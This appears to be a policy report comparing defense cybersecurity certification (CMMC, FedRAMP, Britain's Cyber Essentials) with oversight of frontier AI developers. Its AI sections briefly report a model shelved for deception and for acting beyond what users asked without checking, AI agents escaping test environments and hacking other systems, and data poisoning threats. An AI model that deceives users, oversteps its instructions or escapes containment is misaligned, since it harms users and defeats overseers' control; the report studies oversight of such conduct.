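Defense contractors rely on FedRAMP too. If a machine shop stores controlled drawings in a commercial cloud, its contract requires the cloud service to meet FedRAMP's Moderate baseline or an equivalent standard. According to Secureframe's *FedRAMP Equivalency for CMMC* (2026), contractors assumed for years that a provider's claim of equivalence was enough.

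The Pentagon ended that assumption with a memorandum in December 2023. Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024) explains that a service must either have a FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or High, or get a third-party assessment confirming it meets every control in the Moderate baseline. NDIA's slides, *DFARS 7012 FedRAMP Equivalency*, list the evidence the provider must supply: a security plan, an assessment plan, a report from a FedRAMP assessor (3PAO), and a remediation plan that covers only problems found through continuous monitoring.

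The standard for equivalence can be stricter than the one for authorization. If a service meets 322 of the 323 Moderate controls and has a good plan for the last one, an agency could accept the gap and authorize the service, but it would not count as equivalent.

The Pentagon may have had a reason for this difference, which PreVeil criticized in its comments this summer. Government officials have considered and accepted the gaps in an authorized service, while an equivalent service may have been evaluated only by an assessor that the provider pays. If no official will judge which gaps are tolerable, the simplest rule is to tolerate none. But that rule treats a trivial gap like a dangerous one, and a DIBCAC review of minor gaps would be a more sensible safeguard.

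Equivalency also puts more responsibility on the contractor. Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo* says that the contractor, not the cloud provider, carries the risk if the service falls short. A shop with 12 employees probably can't judge evidence on 323 controls, so an authorized service is usually safer, though it can be expensive. One small manufacturer complained to the Pentagon about the higher license fees and the consulting and training costs of moving to authorized and government-oriented services.

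The manufacturer's comments appear in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a trade group's response to the CMMC review. The group also worries that the Pentagon will not accept FedRAMP's new Class C as a replacement for Moderate. The security indicators used in 20x may not satisfy the Pentagon's memorandum, which requires every Moderate control. Before the older process closes to new applicants in 2027, contractors will need to know which new services they can use.

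### Who is responsible for which safeguard

Suppose the machine shop keeps its missile drawings in an authorized file-storage service, and the storage provider rents servers from a larger infrastructure company. Each of the three companies is responsible for part of the security work.

| Safeguard | Infrastructure company | Storage provider | Machine shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Guards the server rooms | Relies on the infrastructure company | Locks its own offices and escorts visitors |
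| Repairing software flaws | Maintains the equipment and the software that runs it | Updates the storage software | Updates the workstations that open drawings |
| Multifactor login | Uses it for its own administrators | Uses it for its own staff and offers it to customers | Turns it on for every employee |
| Activity logs | Records access to the servers | Records who opens each file | Reviews the records and investigates anything odd |

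The shop "inherits" the protection of the server rooms, so it can rely on the infrastructure company's safeguard and the evidence for it. Multifactor login is a shared responsibility. If the shop's owner never turns it on, the storage service keeps its authorization, but the shop cannot get Level 2 status. Once an employee saves a drawing to a workstation, the storage provider can no longer protect that copy.

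In practice, the division is often less clear than in the table. One small business in the trade group's response said contractors must work out who meets each requirement, how to demonstrate inherited safeguards, and whether an assessor will accept the provider's evidence. It warned that unclear boundaries lead to duplicated work and security gaps. Universities have a similar complaint. Cummings writes that some SP 800-171 requirements assume an organization manages its own systems on site, but many small contractors depend on a cloud provider for the safeguards and the documents.

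Part of the solution is already in M-24-15, which directs FedRAMP to provide a list of responsibilities and secure setup instructions for each service. If the Pentagon told assessors to accept these lists, thousands of contractors using the same few services would not each have to draw up their own.

### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

An assessor's mistake affects every customer that reuses the assessment. Suppose an assessor has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in the appointment system. If five agencies rely on one assessment, there is a 20 percent chance that none of them learns about the flaw. If each ordered its own assessment and the assessors' mistakes were independent, the chance that all five would miss it is:

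0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03 percent

The real advantage of separate assessments would be smaller, because assessors who follow the same procedures tend to miss the same things. Five assessments would also cost far more than one. Some of that money would probably be better spent on a deeper assessment of the services that agencies reuse most. Young suggested these services as candidates for joint approval by several agencies, since no single agency's impact rating reflects the harm to all the agencies that depend on a service if it goes down.

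Assessment is also concentrated. Coalfire says it is associated with 5,950 of the 11,738 uses it counted, or 50.7 percent. The company presents this as a reason to hire it, but such concentration also means that a weakness in its methods could affect about half of all reuse.

Reuse can also fail when the assessor finds the flaws, because the customer may not read the report. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined five military systems that ran on three commercial cloud services. All three services had the right FedRAMP authorization and a second approval from the Pentagon, which can require up to 47 additional controls. The official responsible for each system had to review the assessment results and later monitoring reports, but did not have to repeat the assessments.

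None of the five officials reviewed everything they were supposed to. The Army official thought the earlier approvals had dealt with the risks, and the Marine Corps official never asked for the documents. Two others relied on scans of their own systems, which did not reveal the cloud provider's weaknesses. The fifth claimed to have read the initial files but had no evidence of it, and did not review the later reports.

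The auditors found significant unfixed flaws in the three services, though the published report redacts the number. Some of the flaws could let attackers bypass login checks or give themselves more access.

The auditors suspected a wider problem, but five systems that were not randomly sampled cannot show how common this is. Still, the case shows that collecting more evidence has limits, since the officials could have learned about open flaws from reports that already existed. The legal presumption may make this kind of neglect more likely, because a busy official who is told to trust an assessment can easily conclude that there is no need to read it.

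Reuse also means that one customer's careful review can protect the others. If the clinics find a flaw in the appointment system and the provider repairs it, the parks agency is safer too. M-24-15 requires an agency that finds an authorization deficient to tell FedRAMP, so other customers can learn from that agency's finding.

### Accepting work done under other frameworks

During the 2026 review, contractors asked the Pentagon to also accept assessments done outside CMMC. One company cited in the trade group's response already pays for yearly independent assessments against SP 800-171 and the larger federal catalog, SP 800-53. It objected to having to prepare another security plan and go through a separate CMMC assessment. Hive Systems reports that the Pentagon's task force has listed credit for overlapping work among its options.

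This company has a good case because its assessors already check the standard that CMMC uses. The Pentagon would still need to know that they examined the systems holding the CUI. Even an excellent report on a company's payroll system contains no information about the network where it keeps missile drawings.

The case for reuse is weaker when frameworks have different purposes. A healthcare company argued that federal health privacy rules and other regulations already cover its systems, so CMMC adds work without measurably improving security. But it also said that medical device makers generally do not support federally validated encryption, which SP 800-171 requires for CUI. A hospital could therefore follow the health rules and still miss a CMMC requirement. The Pentagon might reasonably decide that hospitals do not need that safeguard, but it should do so openly rather than treat the two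 sets of rules as equivalent.

A proposed rule for civilian agencies' contracts would use Revision 3 of SP 800-171, while CMMC uses Revision 2. A company that sells to both civilian agencies and the Pentagon could therefore have to maintain two security plans for the same network.

FedRAMP has been more willing to accept outside assessments, but mainly for low-risk uses. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* reports that FedRAMP proposed accepting CMMC Level 2 assessments, among others, for its entry tier, Class A. CMMC is not among the three reviews that Class A now accepts. M-24-15 allows FedRAMP to recognize outside frameworks at higher impact levels if they match its own closely enough, but services authorized this way must still meet FedRAMP's continuous monitoring requirements.

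The Pentagon could give credit for individual requirements instead of accepting or rejecting whole certificates. An assessor could accept a recent independent test of multifactor login on the same systems and check only the requirements that the other framework left out. This would require an official comparison of the frameworks, which the government would have to update whenever a framework changed. It would also require consistent assessors, because the Pentagon can hardly rely on other programs' results if its own assessors disagree about what counts as a pass. The small business that complained about unclear responsibilities also said that C3PAOs can reach different conclusions about the same network.

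## Whether certified organizations are more secure

The best test of CMMC would compare how often attackers stole information from contractors certified by outsiders and from contractors that assessed themselves. The Pentagon has had little chance to run this test because it suspended outside assessment before making it a general requirement. The companies that already have Level 2 certificates chose to get them early and were probably already more secure than average.

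Counting the break-ins that contractors must report to the Pentagon could also mislead. A company with good activity logs will notice intrusions that a careless company misses, so certified companies could report more break-ins while suffering fewer. The closest evidence comes from other programs, including a British one that also has a self-assessed tier and an independently tested one.

### Britain's Cyber Essentials

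The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organizations against common internet attacks. It grew out of investigations by a forerunner of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) into attacks on several large organizations. According to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an NCSC post by Anne W, the attackers were capable but did not use cutting-edge techniques, and one or more of five safeguards would have stopped them.

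Those safeguards are firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an organization completes an online self-assessment, gets its board to sign off, and sends supporting documents to an outside body for review. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements but adds independent tests on a sample of the organization's systems. Organizations must renew every year. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports a record 61,430 certificates, up 20 percent in a year.

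*Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never had a certificate. Of the certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the scheme's safeguards had improved their protection against common attacks. The evaluation did not measure whether certificate holders had suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and victims may not disclose them.

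An organization's confidence in its own security is a poor measure of how secure it is. Organizations that had never been certified were about as confident as certificate holders, which the evaluators attributed to likely overconfidence. Certificate holders were more worried about becoming victims (5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others), perhaps because learning about security makes people less complacent.

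The evaluation has a serious self-selection problem. Certificate holders said they would very probably have adopted the safeguards anyway, with average ratings of 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10 for the five areas. If they were right, certification changed little. The evaluators suspected that some were overestimating themselves, and several holders said in interviews that the process had exposed weaknesses they did not know about. The evaluators could not match the two groups in detail, so any difference between them might have existed before certification.

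Marl International, a lighting manufacturer in one of the evaluation's case studies, went through both tiers. In its self-assessment, it found that it already had about 90 percent of what it needed. When it later moved up to Plus, the outside assessment found things that "weren't quite right", and the company fixed them. This is one manager's recollection, but the Cyber AB had a similar experience when it assessed itself before DIBCAC did.

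The evidence for the safeguards themselves is stronger. Pye Tait Consulting cites two studies by Such and colleagues. The 2015 study examined 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the safeguards dealt with 99 percent of them. The 2019 study looked at 20 small and medium-sized companies and found that, of the 137 flaws that affected at least one company, the safeguards fully dealt with 69 percent and partly dealt with another 29 percent. Both studies assume that the safeguards are in place and working, which a certificate is supposed to establish.

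### Fewer insurance claims

Insurance records come closer to measuring real harm. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, says in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that British organizations with annual turnover under £20 million can get free insurance if they certify the whole organization. The standard policy covers up to £25,000.

Certified organizations made 80 percent fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to an NCSC figure based on 2022 data and reported by Pye Tait Consulting. By late 2024 the NCSC was using a newer figure of 92 percent, which Anne W says came from the provider of the free insurance.

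These are large differences, but self-selection could produce them even if certification did nothing. Suppose careful companies make 1 claim per 1,000 policies and careless ones make 20. If 95 percent of certified companies are careful, but only 10 percent of uncertified ones are, the claims per 1,000 policies would be:

certified: (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 20) = 1.95

uncertified: (0.10 × 1) + (0.90 × 20) = 18.1

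The certified group would make 89 percent fewer claims. The two groups have to be extremely different to get this result, so the safeguards probably account for part of the real gap, though the published figures do not show how much.

The insurance figures also do not separate the basic Cyber Essentials certificate from Cyber Essentials Plus, so they cannot show what independent testing adds. A company claims on its insurance when it notices a loss, but a spy who copies a missile drawing may leave no sign, and the company may lose no money. Cyber Essentials does not try to stop advanced, targeted attacks, which are a large part of what worries the Pentagon.

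In 2023, St. James's Place, a wealth management firm, began requiring its partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* quotes the firm's head of cybersecurity as saying that incidents had since fallen by about 80 percent. Self-selection is less of a problem because the partners had to certify. But the article mentions no comparison group, and a company that imposes a new security rule may well make other improvements at the same time.

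A different bias could make certification look worse than it is. Ipsos's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same British organizations more than once. Those that had suffered a harmful incident before their first interview were more likely to have improved their adherence to the five safeguards by the second. But 57 percent of them reported another harmful incident, while only 16 percent of those that had reported no incident the first time went on to report a harmful one. If frequent targets are more likely to adopt the safeguards, then in a simple comparison the safeguards could falsely appear to attract attackers.

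### Break-ins at an approved provider

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's online email service. IT Brew (2024) reports that they reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. CIO Dive reports that they stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department. According to ProPublica, the hackers got into GCC, a version of Microsoft's cloud for government customers. FedRAMP had authorized GCC for information of "moderate" impact.

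The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), attributes the intrusion to a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and describes the company's security culture as inadequate. FedRAMP's assessments had either missed these errors or failed to get Microsoft to correct them. The State Department, a customer, detected suspicious email activity on June 15, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*.

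This case shows that an authorized service can fail badly, but we can't conclude from it that authorization is useless without knowing how often attackers break into similar services that nobody has assessed.

ProPublica's 2026 investigation of a second Microsoft product, GCC High, shows more about how an approval can go wrong. FedRAMP began reviewing the product in 2020 and asked for diagrams showing where it encrypted data as it moved between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, FedRAMP still did not have what it had asked for, and it ended the review in October 2023. A new team restarted the review in 2024. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

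FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024, with a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Agencies could use the product during the review, and by then defense contractors and several agencies relied on it. The reviewers had found the problem, but the program waited so long to act that refusing authorization would have disrupted all of these users.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, and its liaison blamed the dispute on the lack of a standard for the diagrams. ProPublica does not report that anyone broke into GCC High because of the missing information, so its investigation is evidence about what the FedRAMP label meant, not about whether the product was insecure.

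The outside assessors' role is more worrying for CMMC. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, both hired by Microsoft, had privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share privately any concerns they were unwilling to put in official reports. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and the agency that houses FedRAMP denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest. But FedRAMP's use of a private channel suggests that assessors did not feel free to criticize a paying client in their official reports.

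### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should pay the assessor comes from outside cybersecurity. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, much as defense contractors choose and pay C3PAOs. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial in which some plants instead got auditors who were assigned and paid centrally.

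Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The plants then reduced their pollution.

That last result matters most here because it shows that the plants changed their behavior once they could no longer count on a false pass. More honest reports alone might not have made the air any cleaner. Random assignment also rules out self-selection, which might explain the result in the British insurance data.

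The Pentagon can draw only limited lessons from this. Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' incentives as a package, so we cannot credit the whole effect to central payment. CMMC also has its own protections, such as a second reviewer for each assessment, and nobody has shown that C3PAOs are as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors were. Pollution is also easier to check than network security. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but a network may be insecure even if nobody has broken into it.

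The trial did not compare outside auditors with self-assessment either, so it is a poor argument for trusting contractors to assess themselves. It is a reason to change how C3PAOs get work and how they are paid.

The Pentagon could easily check for inflated self-assessments by counting how many companies report exactly 88 points, the minimum for a conditional pass. If many do, some of them may have worked backwards from the score they needed. Honest companies might also stop improving once they reach 88, so DIBCAC would have to visit a few to find out which explanation was right.

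### What "compliance doesn't equal security" leaves out

Davies's remark that compliance does not equal security is true of Microsoft's email service and could be true of a small contractor. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* points out that a company can have a security plan and still have weak access controls, or have rules for handling CUI without knowing where its CUI is. Such a company has good paperwork but does not comply with the standard, because the standard requires the safeguards to work. An assessor who tests the safeguards should be able to find these failures.

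The usual reply to Davies is that most attackers still get in through basic weaknesses. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them*, reports that the NCSC's latest annual review found that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote access services. Even in recent state-backed incidents, the attackers mostly exploited known flaws, which undercuts the idea that basic safeguards are irrelevant against spies.

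But basic safeguards would not necessarily have prevented 88 percent of the incidents. Phishing can work on a well-run company, and some organizations in the Ipsos survey said staff had clicked on phishing links despite training. Investigators who look only at victims can also mistake a common weakness for a cause. The 2019 auditors found gaps in multifactor login at all nine contractors, so if attackers had breached one of them, investigators would have found a gap that the other eight also had.

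The reply is still persuasive for safeguards whose effect is easy to trace. If attackers enter through a flaw that the company should have repaired months earlier, the repair would have closed that route. Outside assessment probably improves security where it gets companies to make such repairs, though nobody has measured how often CMMC assessments do. According to DefenseScoop, Davies herself acknowledged that the Pentagon must still work out how to prove that contractors are following federal policies.

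To find out whether certified companies are more secure, the Pentagon could copy the Gujarat trial. It could choose contractors at random, pay for C3PAOs to assess half of them, let the other half assess themselves, and send DIBCAC to test both groups a year later. Testing 35 companies in each group would take DIBCAC about a year and could detect a large difference, such as working multifactor login at 80 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other. Reliably detecting a difference between 80 and 70 percent would require about 300 companies in each group, which would take DIBCAC more than eight years at its past pace.

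## How tiers and outside checks are used for frontier AI so far

The leading AI developers mostly judge for themselves how dangerous their models are. Europe has begun to expect some outside testing, and California makes developers publish what they do. Several members of Congress want government checks, but none of their bills has become law.

### Developers' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a framework that names some dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one.

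OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model is rated High if it could give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. It is rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole process of making a threat without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

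OpenAI also does its own measuring. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

The tier OpenAI assigns a model depends on test results, unlike a CMMC level, so weak testing could put a dangerous model in too low a tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, partly allows for this by treating a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. OpenAI has also sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because the company could not rule that out.

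OpenAI's two documents also define serious harm differently. The 2025 framework covers disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, thresholds close to those in California's law. Regulation has therefore made OpenAI account for smaller disasters than it had chosen to track.

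OpenAI has had to apply its top tier for the first time. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on August 7, 2026 that a new model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. That summer it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

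OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's testing, followed two days later and lists evaluations by two outside groups, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These groups supplied evidence, but OpenAI decided what the Critical safeguards should be and whether they were good enough.

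### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns during testing.

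Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is a success for self-assessment, because the company's own employees found the problem and the company gave up a planned release of a model it wanted to sell. The equivalent in defense contracting would be a company that scores itself at 87, one point short of a conditional pass, and declines to bid.

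But the reasons OpenAI gave have little to do with its published tiers. The 2025 framework sets release thresholds for dangerous abilities but lists deception that undermines safeguards only as an area for further research. In August, OpenAI had said that it now required stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently failed that newer standard, and the public does not know exactly what it required. Outsiders could not have used the published framework to predict or check the decision.

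We also can't tell from one case how often self-assessment works. If a developer's tests find a similar problem and its leaders release the model anyway, outsiders may never hear about it. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, following a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer under less scrutiny, or further behind its competitors, might have decided differently.

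OpenAI also decided the consequences of failing. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It could still lower those requirements again without asking anyone outside the company, as long as it met its legal duties.

### When Europe requires outside evaluators

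The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can argue otherwise and the European Commission can add models to the tier. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before testing the model.

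Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. A company that signs it still defines its own detailed risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has to explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

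The Code also expects signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, in addition to their own tests. The two exceptions are when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty, and when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process.

A developer that has fully assessed a large model can skip the outside evaluation for a smaller, cheaper version if that version scores no higher on relevant tests, creates no new ways to cause harm, and has no known differences in behavior or safeguards that would raise the risk. This seems sensible, since scarce evaluators would otherwise spend their time on models that are probably less dangerous than ones they have already seen.

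The weakness is that the developer makes the comparison. FedRAMP takes a similar risk when it lets a cloud provider decide that a change is "adaptive" and needs no assessor. The name GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a modest update to a model OpenAI had just released, but OpenAI found that Astra behaved too badly to release. A developer that compared only the two models' abilities could miss a change like that, so the requirement to compare behavior too is important.

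OpenAI uses the same rule to decide when to revise its reports to regulators. Every six months, it considers whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it sees no need if the model is similarly safe or safer. Its published framework is vaguer than the Code about outside input, and says only that the company "may" seek it from external experts, including independent evaluators. This framework is a summary, so the version for regulators may contain a firmer commitment.

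Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). These powers also apply to companies that have signed the Code.

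The Commission may soon use them. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would cover how the companies contained their models during testing, not whether they put the models in the right risk tier.

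### Publication rules in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Because the law sets the tier by training compute and revenue, no one has to measure what the model can do.

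Each of these developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and then follow it. The law leaves the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards to the developer.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, which could be not at all. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing it.

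New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it close to California's law. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the safety thresholds | The developer | The developer |
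| Independent audit required | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception resembles the False Claims Act's treatment of honest mistakes, although California's penalties are much smaller. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3 percent. A $1 million fine would matter little to the larger developers, but they may worry about bad publicity.

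These laws make self-assessment easier to check than it was in defense contracting before 2020, when contractors did not even have to send the Pentagon a score. A Californian developer must publish its commitments, and an employee who sees it breaking them can report it to the state with legal protection from retaliation.

### The federal government's voluntary tests

The US has no general federal law on testing frontier models. A June 2026 executive order instead called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

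In practice, the government has had more power than this suggests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

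A developer might therefore reasonably doubt that it could refuse a test. It would also have trouble preparing for one, because officials would not disclose details of the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Critics complain about CMMC's 110 requirements, but contractors can read them in advance.

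Keeping the test questions secret has some justification, because a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help a developer train its model to pass, or help someone trying to build a weapon. These risks are a much weaker reason to hide which models the government tests, who makes the decision, or what happens to a model that fails.

### Bills before Congress

One of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

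Three major proposals for frontier AI were under discussion by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act started as a bipartisan House bill in July. Its duties would vary with the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since put forward the revised version that Transformer describes, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Under such a law, an auditor would have to judge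 a developer against its own promises or against standards written by someone else.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The closest CMMC rule is that a company cannot win a contract without the required status. That company can still sell to other customers, whereas a developer without approval could not release its model at all.

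The SAFE AI Act would go further and put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch a model during development. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, and let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

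Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

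Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a license. For CMMC, this would be like letting any consultancy issue Level 2 certificates without Cyber AB authorization or a DIBCAC check. Few organizations can test frontier models well, so a slow licensing process could create the kind of shortage the Pentagon cited when it suspended outside assessment. Without licenses, though, a developer could hire an evaluator with little expertise and present the result as independent.

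Licensing evaluators seems worthwhile if the regulator tests their competence. The Cyber AB's weak staffing checks show that such testing does not happen automatically. A license also would not stop an evaluator from trying to please the developer that pays it.

### AVERI's levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how thorough an outside check is. The paper comes from AVERI, a research institute founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's own claims. At AAL-1, they examine particular AI systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they continuously verify what the company does, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

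Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. At AAL-1, auditors might spend a few weeks prompting the model and reading the developer's test results. They would have to trust that the developer had given them the same model it planned to sell. To reach AAL-4, they would need some way to confirm this themselves, and to detect whether the developer later changed the model or removed a safeguard.

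*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels need technical methods that are not ready yet.

AVERI's levels are more like FedRAMP's classes than CMMC's levels, because a higher level means better evidence but not necessarily more safeguards, so a company could reach a high assurance level and still get a bad report. Unlike CMMC's levels, AVERI's do not include self-assessment.

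The paper also covers the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions. A good score on a dangerous-capability test means less if managers could have ignored a bad one. The paper discusses the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, along with some alternatives. CMMC left this problem in place with its C3PAOs.

The levels are still a proposal, and no government requires them by law. A developer could choose a low level or refuse an audit without breaking any of the rules described here. The levels would have more force if customers, investors or regulators required a particular one.

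### Section 1513 and the link to CMMC

Congress has already connected AI to CMMC in one law. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defense policy act enacted in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The framework must, as far as feasible, extend existing programs such as CMMC, and the Pentagon must then use its purchasing rules to make contractors follow it.

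The framework has to cover theft, tampering, dishonest insiders and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data that a model learns from. It applies to a model's source code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Protection must be proportional to the harm that could result if someone stole or altered the system. The most capable systems would need protection similar to what the government's national security systems have.

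These rules cover the security of AI systems but not what the models can do, so a company could protect a model's weights perfectly and still sell the Pentagon a model that deceives the officers using it.

Still, the Pentagon can't set the security tiers sensibly without knowing something about what the models can do. A stolen model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems is far more dangerous than one that can only sort invoices. Someone would have to test both to know which needs more protection.

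Progress on the framework may be slow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for it, only a June 16, 2026 deadline for an update to Congress. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. If the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC during the pause, no outside assessor would have to check them.

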